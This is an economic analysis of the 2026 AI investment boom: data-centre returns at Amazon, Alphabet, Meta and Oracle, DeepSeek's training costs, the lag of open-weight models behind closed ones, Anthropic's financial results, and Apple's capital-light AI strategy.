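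Each company's fear of having too little capacity also adds to the risk that all of them end up with too much. Melissa Otto of S&P Global, quoted by Gerut, expected spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Anyone planning a single data centre has little influence on that total, but it will largely determine what spare capacity is worth in 2028.

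### Meta's lack of a cloud business

Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle can weigh their spending on data centres against signed customer orders, but Meta has had no such orders. It uses its data centres to decide what people see on Facebook and Instagram, place advertisements and train its own models, so it has to recover the spending mostly through advertising.

In May 2026 Zuckerberg began to talk publicly about an alternative, telling shareholders that Meta could rent or sell any surplus computing. According to TechRadar, he added that companies approached Meta almost every week, asking for access to its models or offering to buy its computing for more than Meta had paid. On 1 July Bloomberg reported that Meta was forming a business to do this, and Meta's shares rose nearly 9%, according to Axios' *Meta stock soars as Mark Zuckerberg explores cloud business* (2026). Zuckerberg then confirmed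 that Meta was exploring the idea, as Dina reported on 9 July in *Zuckerberg* (2026).

Meta was considering two ways to sell its AI computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta reportedly plans to rent out its AI compute*. It could sell developers access to AI models that run on its own machines, including its Muse Spark model, or it could rent out the bare chips as CoreWeave does. Either would put it in a market where Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about two thirds of the business.

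Meta also probably has little computing capacity to sell at the moment, since it is renting so much from others. It has agreed to pay neoclouds roughly $48 billion for chip capacity, and Amazon listed it among the companies that signed new AWS agreements in the autumn. The cloud plan looks more like insurance against a later surplus than a second source of income, though the jump in the share price suggests that investors valued the insurance.

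### What the spending has earned so far

The cloud businesses have grown quickly, and their margins have widened. Google Cloud's figures in the table come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

| July to September 2026 | AWS | Google Cloud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $46.0 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Growth on a year earlier | 39% | 103% |
| Operating profit | $17.8 billion | $11.1 billion |
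| Operating margin | 39% | 36% |
| Operating margin a year earlier | 35% | 24% |

AWS grew at its fastest rate in nearly five years, and Jassy expects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Some of Google Cloud's growth came from selling TPU systems outright, which does not require Alphabet to own a data centre. Oracle's revenue from renting out computing rose 121% to $7.4 billion.

Dividing the extra profit by the money spent gives a rough return. AWS's profit was $6.4 billion higher in the quarter than a year earlier, or about $26 billion higher at a yearly rate. Amazon's capital expenditure was about $116 billion in the year to September 2025 and $211 billion in the year after. The return was 22% if the earlier year's spending produced the extra profit, or 12% if the later year's did. The same calculation for Google Cloud gives 39% or 19%.

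These returns are before tax but after depreciation, which already covers repayment of the principal, so they can be below 10% and still meet Krishna's threshold. Under the split between chips and buildings used for IBM, a data centre that earned exactly 10% over its life would show a yearly profit of about 6.5 cents per dollar spent. The cloud spending has exceeded that so far, but the comparison is crude. Some of the extra profit came from older business that has little to do with AI, and prices reflect a shortage. The chips also have to keep earning this much for years, which they have not yet done.

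Advertising is harder to assess. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), Meta's advertising revenue rose 26%, with 10% more advertisements shown at prices 14% higher, and Meta credits its AI systems with some of the growth. The increase came to $13 billion in one quarter. But excluding the legal charge, Meta's costs rose about 36% and its operating margin fell from 40% to 35%, based on figures in Meta (2026).

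Google's search revenue grew 12%, and Pichai credited AI for the fastest growth in search queries in five years. But clicks on advertisements rose 8% in the third quarter, less than the 11% over the first nine months (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). More searching has not so far brought a matching rise in paid clicks. Neither company has published what its advertising would have earned without the extra computing, so outsiders cannot separate AI's contribution from ordinary growth.

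Some of the largest reported profits are poor evidence of a return on data centres. Alphabet earned $112 billion in the second quarter, but 69% of that was unrealised gains on its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon's second-quarter profit included $53.4 billion in pre-tax gains, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. These gains bring in no cash until the companies sell the stakes, and Anthropic's value depends on the same demand for AI that the data centres were built to serve.

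### When the outflow would be a bad sign

A company that builds quickly runs short of cash even when every project is sound, as the example of the yearly chip order showed. Depreciation roughly measures what a company would spend if it only replaced what wore out. Alphabet's depreciation in the third quarter was $8.4 billion. If it had spent only that, its free cash flow would have been about $34 billion instead of minus $9 billion. The $34 billion is too high, because depreciation lags behind spending during a boom, but it shows that Alphabet's existing business still produces a great deal of cash.

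The lag between spending and depreciation matters more for profits. Alphabet's depreciation rose 49% over the year, while its capital expenditure rose 114%. If Alphabet kept spending at the third quarter's rate for one more year, with 65% going on servers that last six years and the rest on buildings that last about 20, that year's spending would add about $6.5 billion to quarterly depreciation. Google Cloud now earns $11.1 billion a quarter. If revenue keeps pace, margins will hold. If margins fall for several quarters after the new sites open, even with the chips fully in use, the company spent more on them than it will recover from customers.

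Falling rents on chips that their owners have not yet paid off would be an early warning of losses, as would big customers asking to shrink or delay their contracts. Large write-downs would confirm the losses, but only later. For Meta, the warning sign would be advertising revenue continuing to grow more slowly than costs.

The four companies could not all stop spending equally quickly if such signs appeared. Alphabet listed $1.08 trillion of commitments in its third-quarter filing, some stretching past 2031, so it would have to keep paying for a while, though it could use money from its search business. Oracle has promised customers capacity it has not yet built and has a much smaller business to support it. If one of its largest customers could not pay, Oracle would still owe the money it had raised to build the data centres.

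## DeepSeek and open-weight models: are AI models becoming interchangeable?

IBM's plan depends on AI models becoming commodities, products so alike that buyers choose on price. Companies that spend billions on training need at least their newest models not to become commodities. The prospect that they would alarmed investors in January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, had released the open-weight model V3 in late December, and on 20 January it released R1, which reasons step by step before it answers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) rated R1 as comparable to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and repeated a popular claim that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much to train as its rivals. On 27 January Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value, according to *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026).

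If a company could train a near-frontier model for less than $6 million, the industry might need far fewer chips. AI shares soon recovered and spending kept rising, but it remained unclear whether anyone could charge much for a model.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek (2024) estimated in its technical report on V3 that the model's final training cost $5.576 million. The training took 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip. The main run accounted for $5.33 million of the total and used 2,048 chips to process 14.8 trillion tokens in just under two months.

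The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and, because it uses a rental price, the cost of buying the chips. At an assumed $40,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $82 million. V3 also gained some of its reasoning ability from a DeepSeek model in the R1 series, whose development cost is not included.

About a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing went to the final training runs of released models. If DeepSeek's proportions were similar, its research computing for V3 would have cost about $56 million, ten times the cost of its final run. That is a guess, but it shows why comparing one company's final run with another's whole budget is misleading.

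Some papers also give the figure for the wrong model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) gives "under $6 million" as the cost of R1 and calls it roughly a thousandth of what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had forecast for frontier models in 2025 and 2026. But DeepSeek published that figure for V3, and R1 took further training. V3 matched closed models that had been on sale for months.

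DeepSeek's efficiency was real, though. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design known as mixture of experts, which saves most of the computation. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked DeepSeek's reported 2.8 million chip hours against standard formulas that estimate training computation from a model's size and training data. The formulas give about 2.5 million. DeepSeek had found an efficient design that still followed the usual relationship between scale and computation, and it published the details, so rivals could copy it.

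### Two identical models

Suppose two developers have each spent $1.5 billion training a model, and customers can't tell the two apart. Inference costs $2 per million tokens, and both developers charge $10. Customers use 100 trillion tokens a month, split equally between the two, so each developer earns $400 million a month above its inference costs.

If one of them drops its price to $9.90, it takes all the customers and earns $790 million a month. The other then has to go lower still. Each cut is profitable for the developer that makes it until the price reaches $2, where neither recovers any of its training cost. That cost doesn't keep the price up, because the developers have already spent the money, and selling at $2.01 is better than not selling.

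When a developer releases a model's weights, any company with enough chips can offer the same model, so the developer has to compete with them all.

The price falls to $2 only if each developer has enough chips to serve everybody, and in 2026 few did. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. A developer in that position gains nothing by cutting its price, so even identical models can sell for well above cost during a shortage. Moonshot still planned to publish K3's weights ten days after the launch. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggests a practical reason, which is that other companies could then run the model on their own computers and spread it much further than Moonshot could with its own chips.

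### What a three-month lead has to earn

Now suppose one of the two developers trains a better model, and customers will pay $5 more per million tokens for it. It can charge just under $7 while its rival sells at $2. It then keeps the whole market and earns about $500 million a month above running costs. If that lasts three months, it has recovered $1.5 billion, which is what a frontier training run costs in 2026 according to Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*. If the rival catches up after two months, the developer is $500 million short. The rule is

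earnings needed per month = cost of the model ÷ months of lead

where earnings means revenue above running costs. Adding research makes it much harder to meet. If the final run is only a tenth of the research computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, a three-month lead has to bring in $5 billion a month.

Matsuoka expects the final training run to become far more expensive. He assumes that each year's frontier run uses 2.5 times as much computation as the last, while the cost of a given amount of computation falls by 25% a year. The cost of a run then grows about 1.9-fold a year and reaches $18 billion by 2030. If memory chips stay scarce and computation gets only 10% cheaper each year, the cost of a run grows 2.25-fold a year and reaches $38 billion.

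Copying gets cheaper over the same period. A developer can start from an open-weight model and train it further, partly on a stronger model's answers, a method known as distillation. Matsuoka expects the cost of matching the previous frontier this way to fall from tens of millions of dollars towards $5 million. Today a frontier run costs about 40 times as much as a good-enough copy, and by 2030 it would cost between 3,600 and 7,400 times as much.

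The table applies the rule to his figures for the final run alone.

| Cost of the run | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.5 billion (2026) | $0.5 billion a month | $0.25 billion | $0.13 billion |
| $18 billion (2030, cheaper memory) | $6 billion a month | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $38 billion (2030, scarce memory) | $12.7 billion a month | $6.3 billion | $3.2 billion |

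For comparison, Anthropic's entire revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $5.7 billion a month. Matsuoka thinks the market will split like the one for cars, with a minority of customers paying luxury prices for frontier models and most everyday work going to cheap open-weight ones. His paper is a set of scenarios built on assumed growth rates, so its figures for 2030 are much less certain than their precision suggests. The copies also depend on other companies paying for the frontier models they imitate and the open-weight models they start from.

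### Why rivals keep raising their spending

*Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), by the economist John Sutton, explains why some industries keep only a few large firms however big the market grows. Technology fixes some one-off costs, such as that of building an efficient factory, so more firms can afford to enter as the market grows. But firms choose how much to spend on advertising and research, and spending more makes customers willing to pay more. Sutton called these endogenous sunk costs. A larger market makes it more valuable to have the better product, so firms raise their spending, and those that can't keep up leave.

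In a standard textbook model, N equal firms share a market in which customers spend S a year, and each firm earns S ÷ N² before fixed costs. New firms enter until those earnings just cover the fixed cost. If customers spend $100 billion a year and the fixed cost is $4 billion, the market supports five firms. If spending rises to $400 billion and the fixed cost doesn't change, it supports ten. But if the firms respond to the larger market by raising their fixed spending to $16 billion each, it still supports only five.

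*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models how much a developer with no competitors would choose to spend on training. Each customer buys only if the AI is good enough for their task, so a developer with a better AI attracts more buyers and can charge more. To improve quality, the developer has to increase both the size of the AI and the amount of training data, and doubling both quadruples the cost of training. The paper cites estimates that this improves quality, measured by how well the AI predicts text, by only 13% to 27%.

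Whether heavy spending on training is worthwhile depends on how much customers will pay for quality. Hao and Merrill find that if each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price, the industry is spending more on training than would maximise profit. Current spending makes sense only if each doubling adds about 1.7 times as much as the one before, and only while developers are short of computing rather than training data. If they were short of data, cheaper chips should lead them to spend less on training, but they have been spending more.

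Hao and Merrill deliberately leave out competition. Sutton's argument suggests that a firm with rivals buys quality not only to sell more, as a monopolist does, but also to avoid losing the customers it has. The industry could therefore spend more than Hao and Merrill's monopolist would, even if each firm acts sensibly.

Their figures can also go into Sutton's model, at least roughly. If the fixed cost rises in proportion to quality raised to the power β, the number of surviving firms satisfies

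2(N − 1)² ÷ N = β

and the size of the market drops out. Hao and Merrill's estimates imply a β between about 6 and 11 if customers pay in proportion to quality, which leaves room for four to seven firms. Nobody should treat this as a forecast, since quality on a prediction test is a poor stand-in for usefulness, but it shows how a huge market could support only a handful of frontier developers. Those developers would earn enough to cover their training, and not much more.

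### The cost of changing models

Two models can score the same on every test and still not be interchangeable for a company that has built its product around one of them. The company has written instructions that suit that model, connected the model to company data and learned where it tends to fail. Suppose the company pays $10 million a year for the model, a rival offers an equally good one for $8 million, and switching would cost $3 million in rewriting and testing. If it switched, the company would be $1 million worse off after one year and $1 million better off after two. The current supplier can therefore charge somewhat more than the rival, but not indefinitely.

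*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models how a supplier exploits this over two periods, with a competitor appearing in the second. The supplier chooses its fee and how much technical information and access to give customers. Openness makes its AI model easier to adopt, but also makes it easier for customers to switch to the competitor later.

If customers learn little from using the model, the supplier charges a high fee, opens everything and accepts that they will leave. If they learn more, the supplier keeps the high fee but restricts openness to retain them. If they learn a great deal, the supplier cuts its fee, because early use builds experience that ties customers to it, and earns the money back later. So a price cut can be a way to gain pricing power and doesn't always mean that a supplier is losing it.

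Customers are less locked in when they can apply what they have learned with one model to another. Cursor, a programming tool, already combines models from several developers, and companies that do this can switch more cheaply. Software companies that buy AI by the token, such as Salesforce and SAP, have an interest in staying able to switch.

### How prices have moved

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen sharply. Nicolas cites the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that AI text at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost $60 per million tokens in 2021 and six cents in 2024, an average fall of tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates a yearly fall of about 13-fold.

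Prices for the newest models have fallen much less. Anthropic reported that price cuts on new versions and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is roughly 3.5% of what it would otherwise have earned, whereas a price that falls tenfold in a year falls by 44% in a quarter. Anthropic's customers mostly moved to newer models instead of buying last year's ability at a fraction of the price.

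The price gap between some open-weight models and their closed competitors has also narrowed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. In mid-2026 Matsuoka put the price of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at about a sixth of its closed competitors' prices. In October Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This was the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

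These comparisons involve different pairs of models, so they don't establish a trend. Moonshot also set its October price twelve days before it was due to publish the weights, when no other company could sell the model. Still, the developer of the best open-weight model thought customers would pay as much for it as for an OpenAI model.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

The gap between open-weight and closed models is usually measured in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model first reaching a score on an index of tests and an open-weight model matching it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on 3 December 2026, 93 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. R1, the model that caused the panic, was 130 days behind when it came out, which is further than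 Kimi K3.1 Pro is now.

Other groups have used different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and has a separate one for cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute describes cybersecurity tests it ran itself. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine tests whose questions are public with eight whose questions are secret.

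| Source | What it tested | Lag of the best open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
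| *How far behind are open models?* | Secret tests | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and secret tests matters most to buyers, because developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its usefulness. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own selection of tests. They still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better tools around it. They write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the tasks that earned Anthropic its fortune.

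Cloutier and colleagues see the gap between closed and open-weight models opening and closing in cycles. A closed developer finds a new way to make models more useful and jumps ahead, then others work out how it was done. An open-weight model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, whose release they treat as the start of the current era of AI agents. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but they base this on only three eras.

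The cycles also make any single measurement unreliable. In October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points below the best closed model. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Dborin's *Prediction* extrapolated the narrowing gap and forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so developers' unreleased models may be further ahead.

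### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic earns its money from its models, so its results are a good test of whether customers treat models as interchangeable. Its revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, then $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), which means that customers who were already buying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. These results are evidence against Grogan's claim in March that the era of foundation models was over.

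If Anthropic's models had been interchangeable with Kimi, many of those customers could have halved their bills. The data firm PitchBook gives one reason they didn't. Its *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, but that the cost of switching lasts. Customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems they use to test and release software, and a new model can't easily replace it.

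Anthropic's profits are less impressive than its revenue. Its operating expenses, including the training of new models, were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. Excluding stock-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, it made a profit of $2.46 billion, or 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the previous quarter. Revenue from customers therefore covers nearly all of Anthropic's expenses, including research. That would be impossible if competition had pushed prices down to the cost of inference.

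The shortage of computing may support Anthropic's prices, since rivals can't serve all of its customers, but it also raises Anthropic's costs. The company spent $5 billion in the quarter on computing under short-term contracts, about half of its computing bill, and said this costs significantly more than capacity under long-term deals. Part of what customers paid for Claude therefore went to owners of spare chips. When the shortage ends, Anthropic's prices and costs are both likely to fall, and it is unclear which will fall faster.

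Anthropic's growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) is unsure whether this was a pause or a sign that demand for products like Claude Code is nearing its limit, and points out that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to pay for the computing it has ordered. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's share filing states that the company will lose to rivals unless it manages to use AI to speed up its own research.

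### Who gains if the lag stays the same

A steady lag of three months would be good for buyers whose needs don't change. Once an open-weight model can read invoices well, for example, a buyer who needs only that can ignore the frontier and benefit as the price falls. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will win a growing share of this sort of repetitive work. IBM intends its small models for the same kind of work.

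Other buyers face rivals or attackers who may have a better model. A bank that defends its network with a six-month-old model is vulnerable if attackers have this month's. A software company has a similar problem if its rivals use a newer model to build products faster. These buyers will pay for the newest model, and open-weight models lag about twice as far behind in cybersecurity as on general tests.

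Epoch AI put the lag at three months in October 2025, or about seven points on its index, and at four months in 2026, or about eight points. If the frontier moves faster, each month of lead is worth more to customers, so a lag can grow in value even if it stays the same in months. Nicolas argues on these grounds that developers can profit by staying ahead and don't need a permanent advantage.

But the leaders have to pay for each new model. If each model leads for three months, a developer needs four training runs a year to stay ahead, which costs $6 billion at Matsuoka's price per run for 2026 and $72 billion at the lower of his figures for 2030. A constant lag therefore favours the leaders only while their revenue grows about as fast as their training costs. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster so far.

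Firms that don't train frontier models don't need those models to be fully interchangeable. Apple's bet on similar models from several suppliers, for instance, can succeed even if one supplier is always slightly better, because a close substitute limits what the leader can charge. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $10 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20, so Anthropic can keep a customer only if having the better model and avoiding the trouble of switching are together worth the extra $10 to that customer.

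That limit depends on companies continuing to publish strong models. Meta gave away its Llama models through 2025 but kept the weights of Muse Spark private in 2026, as Xu and colleagues note. According to Interconnects, the long-run gap depends more on economics than on ability, since developers need revenue to pay for the next model. Moonshot may find it harder than Anthropic to earn that revenue, because it gives away its best model and must compete with every company that hosts it.

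## Apple: why its capital spending fell during the boom

Apple needs good AI models, but it earns its money from phones, computers and the services that run on them, so it can use models that other companies have trained. Its capital expenditure fell by 29%, from $12.7 billion to $9.0 billion, in the financial year that ended on 26 September 2026. Apple spent 1.9% of its $479 billion revenue on buildings and equipment. Meanwhile, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were spending more than their operations brought in.

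### A small budget and a great deal of cash

The table's figures for 2021 to 2025 come from Apple's filings, as collected by edgar.tools. The 2026 figures come from Evans's *Apple Q4 financials* (2026) and MacDailyNews' *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026).

| Financial year, $ billion | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
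| 2021 | 104.0 | 11.1 | 93.0 |
| 2022 | 122.2 | 10.7 | 111.4 |
| 2023 | 110.5 | 11.0 | 99.6 |
| 2024 | 118.3 | 9.4 | 108.8 |
| 2025 | 111.5 | 12.7 | 98.8 |
| 2026 | 145.1 | 9.0 | 136.1 |

Apple's capital expenditure stayed between $9 billion and $13 billion in all six years, and 2025 was the high point, so the fall in 2026 was mostly a return to normal. Apple was unusual because its spending hardly changed while its rivals' spending multiplied. In the nine months to June 2026 it spent $6.8 billion on property and equipment, less than the $10.0 billion it recorded in depreciation and amortisation, according to its filing with the American securities regulator, the SEC. Amortisation is the equivalent of depreciation for assets such as patents and licences, so the gap doesn't prove that Apple's equipment was wearing out faster than the company was replacing it.

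Apple's free cash flow rose by $37.3 billion, or 38%. MacDailyNews credits low capital spending with helping, but the cut in capital expenditure accounts for only $3.7 billion of the rise, or a tenth. The rest came from operations, mainly because Apple sold more. iPhone revenue rose 21% to $254.1 billion. Timing also helped, as changes in items such as inventory, supplier bills and other liabilities drained $19.3 billion of cash in the nine months to June 2025 but only $2.9 billion in the same period a year later. That difference explains nearly half of the improvement in operating cash flow between the two periods.

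Low capital spending let Apple return most of the cash from its operations to shareholders. It returned about $102 billion, with $86.4 billion in share buybacks and $15.7 billion in dividends. If Apple had spent 30% of its revenue on capital, a smaller share than Alphabet or Meta spent in the third quarter of 2026, it would have spent $143.6 billion and had only $1.5 billion left of the $145.1 billion its operations produced. To return the same amount to shareholders, it would then have had to borrow or use up most of its $136.9 billion of cash and securities.

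Buybacks earn a modest return. In early November Apple's shares cost about 38 times its yearly earnings per share, so each dollar spent on them bought about 2.7 cents of yearly profit. Each dollar of Amazon's capital expenditure brought AWS 12 to 22 cents of extra yearly profit before tax, by the rough calculation made earlier. This comparison overstates the advantage of data centres, because chips wear out and Apple has no cloud customers to use them. Shareholders can also invest the money from buybacks in Amazon themselves. But if AI data centres keep earning what they earned in 2026, Apple will have passed up a better use of its cash.

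### What Apple's leaders said

Apple has long used a mix of its own and other companies' data centres, and the capacity it rents does not add to its capital expenditure. On an earnings call in October 2025, an analyst asked whether Apple would change this mix, given that its rivals were spending so much and capacity was scarce. Kevan Parekh, Apple's finance chief, replied, "I don't see us moving away from this hybrid model" (transcript by Snell, *This is Tim*).

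Apple owns Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple designed the servers not to keep users' data. Cook said that they already answered some of the questions people ask Siri, and that a factory in Houston had just begun to make more of them. Parekh said that building Private Cloud Compute had added to capital expenditure in 2025.

He also said he expected AI to increase Apple's capital expenditure, but it then fell by $3.7 billion, probably for two reasons. The 2025 figure included an early round of building for Private Cloud Compute, and by February 2026 Apple had arranged to use Google's Gemini models for the next version of Siri, which reduced its need to develop everything itself.

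Apple does train its own models. Cook said on the same call that it puts them on its devices and in Private Cloud Compute, and that it had several more in development. In July 2026 he called the ability to run some requests on the device "very strategic, sort of a competitive weapon", according to *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call* (Oreskovic, 2026). Apple believes that running requests on the device appeals to people who care about privacy. It also saves money. If 500 million people each asked five questions a day, and each answer cost two cents, as in the earlier token example, Apple would spend $50 million a day, or about $18 billion a year, twice its capital expenditure. If phones answered half of the questions, Apple would save $9 billion a year. Smaller models cost much less than two cents an answer, but the bill would still grow with every new user.

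Apple's spending on research and development rose 32% to $45.8 billion, while its revenue grew 15%. Press reports collected in Tsai (2026), *Apple's Q4 2026 Results*, put the increase at $11.2 billion, more than all of Apple's capital expenditure. According to the same reports, Parekh said in April that AI investment came on top of the spending already planned for products. Apple doesn't publish how much of the research budget goes to AI, and the budget also pays for chips and new devices such as the iPhone Duo. Apple deducts research spending from profit in the year it happens, so its $136.1 billion of free cash flow is what remained after paying for it.

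Cook said on the October 2025 earnings call that Apple had committed to invest $600 billion in the United States over four years, with AI among its priorities. Capital expenditure at the 2026 rate would total $36 billion over four years, so nearly all of the pledge must be other spending, such as wages and purchases from suppliers.

### Why cheap models help a company that sells phones

A complement is a product that raises demand for another product when it gets cheaper or better. Cheap petrol, for example, makes cars more attractive. AI models complement phones because a good assistant makes a phone worth more to its owner, and a phone maker gains most when the assistant costs little.

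Suppose a customer would pay $900 for a phone without a good assistant and $1,000 for the same phone with one, and running the assistant over the phone's life costs $10 in computing. If only one developer has a good enough model, it can charge Apple almost $100 per phone and keep nearly all the benefit. If a second developer has a model that customers value at $90, and competition forces its price down to $10, Apple would gain $80 per phone from using it. The first developer can then charge at most $20 for the better model. If the second model improves until customers value it at $98, that limit falls to $12.

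The example leaves out other phone makers. If Samsung can buy the same model at the same price, a good assistant is no reason to choose an iPhone over a Samsung phone, and competition may lead both companies to pass the saving on to customers. Apple is partly protected because it controls the iPhone's software and can give its own assistant closer access to a user's messages, calendar and apps than it gives other companies' assistants. It also competes with its own older phones. An owner who upgrades only has to find the new iPhone better than the old one, whatever Samsung offers. When analysts asked in November 2026 how Apple would make money from AI, Ternus gave hardware as an example and said that AI "offers a compelling reason for upgrading or switching" (Wheatley, 2026, *Apple's stock drops as new CEO John Ternus delivers his first earnings*).

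Free models help Mac sales more directly, because a company that downloads an open-weight model still needs a machine to run it on. Cook told analysts in July that customers were using the small Mac mini to run AI agents and linking several Mac Studio computers to run models close to the frontier, according to AllMind AI's transcript, *Q3 2026 Apple Inc Earnings Call*. Evans lists the clothing company Gap and the auction house Christie's among the firms that run AI on their own Macs. Mac revenue rose 24% in the September quarter, but Apple attributed the growth mainly to the MacBook Pro and the new MacBook Neo laptop, so AI users probably account for only part of it.

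Apple has also begun to charge heavier users. People who pay for its storage plan, iCloud+, get a higher daily limit on the AI features that run in the cloud, according to *He admit it!* (Snell, 2026). Everyone else gets Siri AI, the new version of Siri, as part of the price of the device. Apple therefore records part of that price as revenue over the device's life.

Suppose a phone sells for $1,000 and costs $500 to make, and Apple treats $30 of the price as payment for three years of Siri AI. Apple then records $970 of revenue at the time of sale and $10 in each of the next three years, and it can set this later revenue against the cloud bills. Its gross margin on the sale, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the phone, falls from 50% to about 48.5%. The customer still pays $1,000 at the start, so Apple's cash flow falls only when it pays the cloud bills.

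### The argument for arriving late

Ioannis Ioannou, who teaches strategy at London Business School, made the best-known case that Apple was right to wait. In *While big tech burns cash on AI, Apple waits*, Ioannou (2026) argues that models were becoming commodities. He saw signs of this in developers matching each other's new abilities within months, no developer holding the lead for long, and prices collapsing. If he is right, the profit will go to whoever controls the customer relationship and makes AI work well within other products. Apple had 2.4 billion devices in use by his count, and it could use the best model available at any time. It worked with OpenAI from 2024 and then turned to Google.

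He sees a pattern in Apple's history in which other companies paid to find out what people wanted, and Apple then made a better version that worked with its other products. Portable MP3 players went on sale in 1998, three years before the iPod. BlackBerry, Palm and Nokia led the smartphone market before the iPhone came out in 2007. The German company Bragi sold wireless earbuds two years before Apple's AirPods, and Samsung and Sony had smartwatches well before the Apple Watch.

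A list of successes can't show how often the method works. Apple also entered the smart speaker market late, in 2018, more than three years after Amazon's Echo, and it discontinued its original HomePod in 2021. It was early to voice assistants, putting Siri on the iPhone in 2011, years before Amazon's Alexa, but then let other companies overtake it. Apple also designed the products on Ioannou's list itself, in many cases down to the chips, whereas for AI it has had to go to a competitor for the central component.

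Siri's delays also suggest that Apple did not choose to be this late, since a company that planned to wait would probably not have advertised the product first. In June 2024 Apple announced a more personal Siri that would draw on a user's messages and emails and carry out tasks inside apps. It then used the new AI features to promote the iPhone 16. In March 2025 it said that the improved Siri would take longer than expected, and in October 2025 Cook told analysts that Apple was "making good progress" and would release it the next year. Apple presented the rebuilt Siri AI in June 2026, tested it with the public over the summer and released it in the September quarter, more than two years after the first announcement. Oreskovic writes that Apple had "struggled to develop its own AI models".

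The delay doesn't seem to have hurt sales. Almost all of the 21% growth in iPhone revenue came before Siri AI was available. This supports Ioannou's view that Apple could safely wait, but it also suggests that few people were choosing phones for their AI. When an analyst asked in October 2025 whether AI features mattered to buyers, Cook said they were "a factor" and that he expected them to matter more. He added that Apple did not yet have a detailed survey of iPhone 17 buyers.

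Opinions also differ on whether Apple has the better integration that Ioannou predicted. Cook called the reviews from early users "phenomenal", and Ternus said in November that he was very pleased with the reception, according to notes on the call by MacDailyNews (2026). Wheatley thought Siri AI seemed outdated at launch, because AI agents could already carry out multi-step tasks while Siri still had trouble answering questions. Holiday-quarter sales won't settle the question, because Apple expects parts shortages to limit them.

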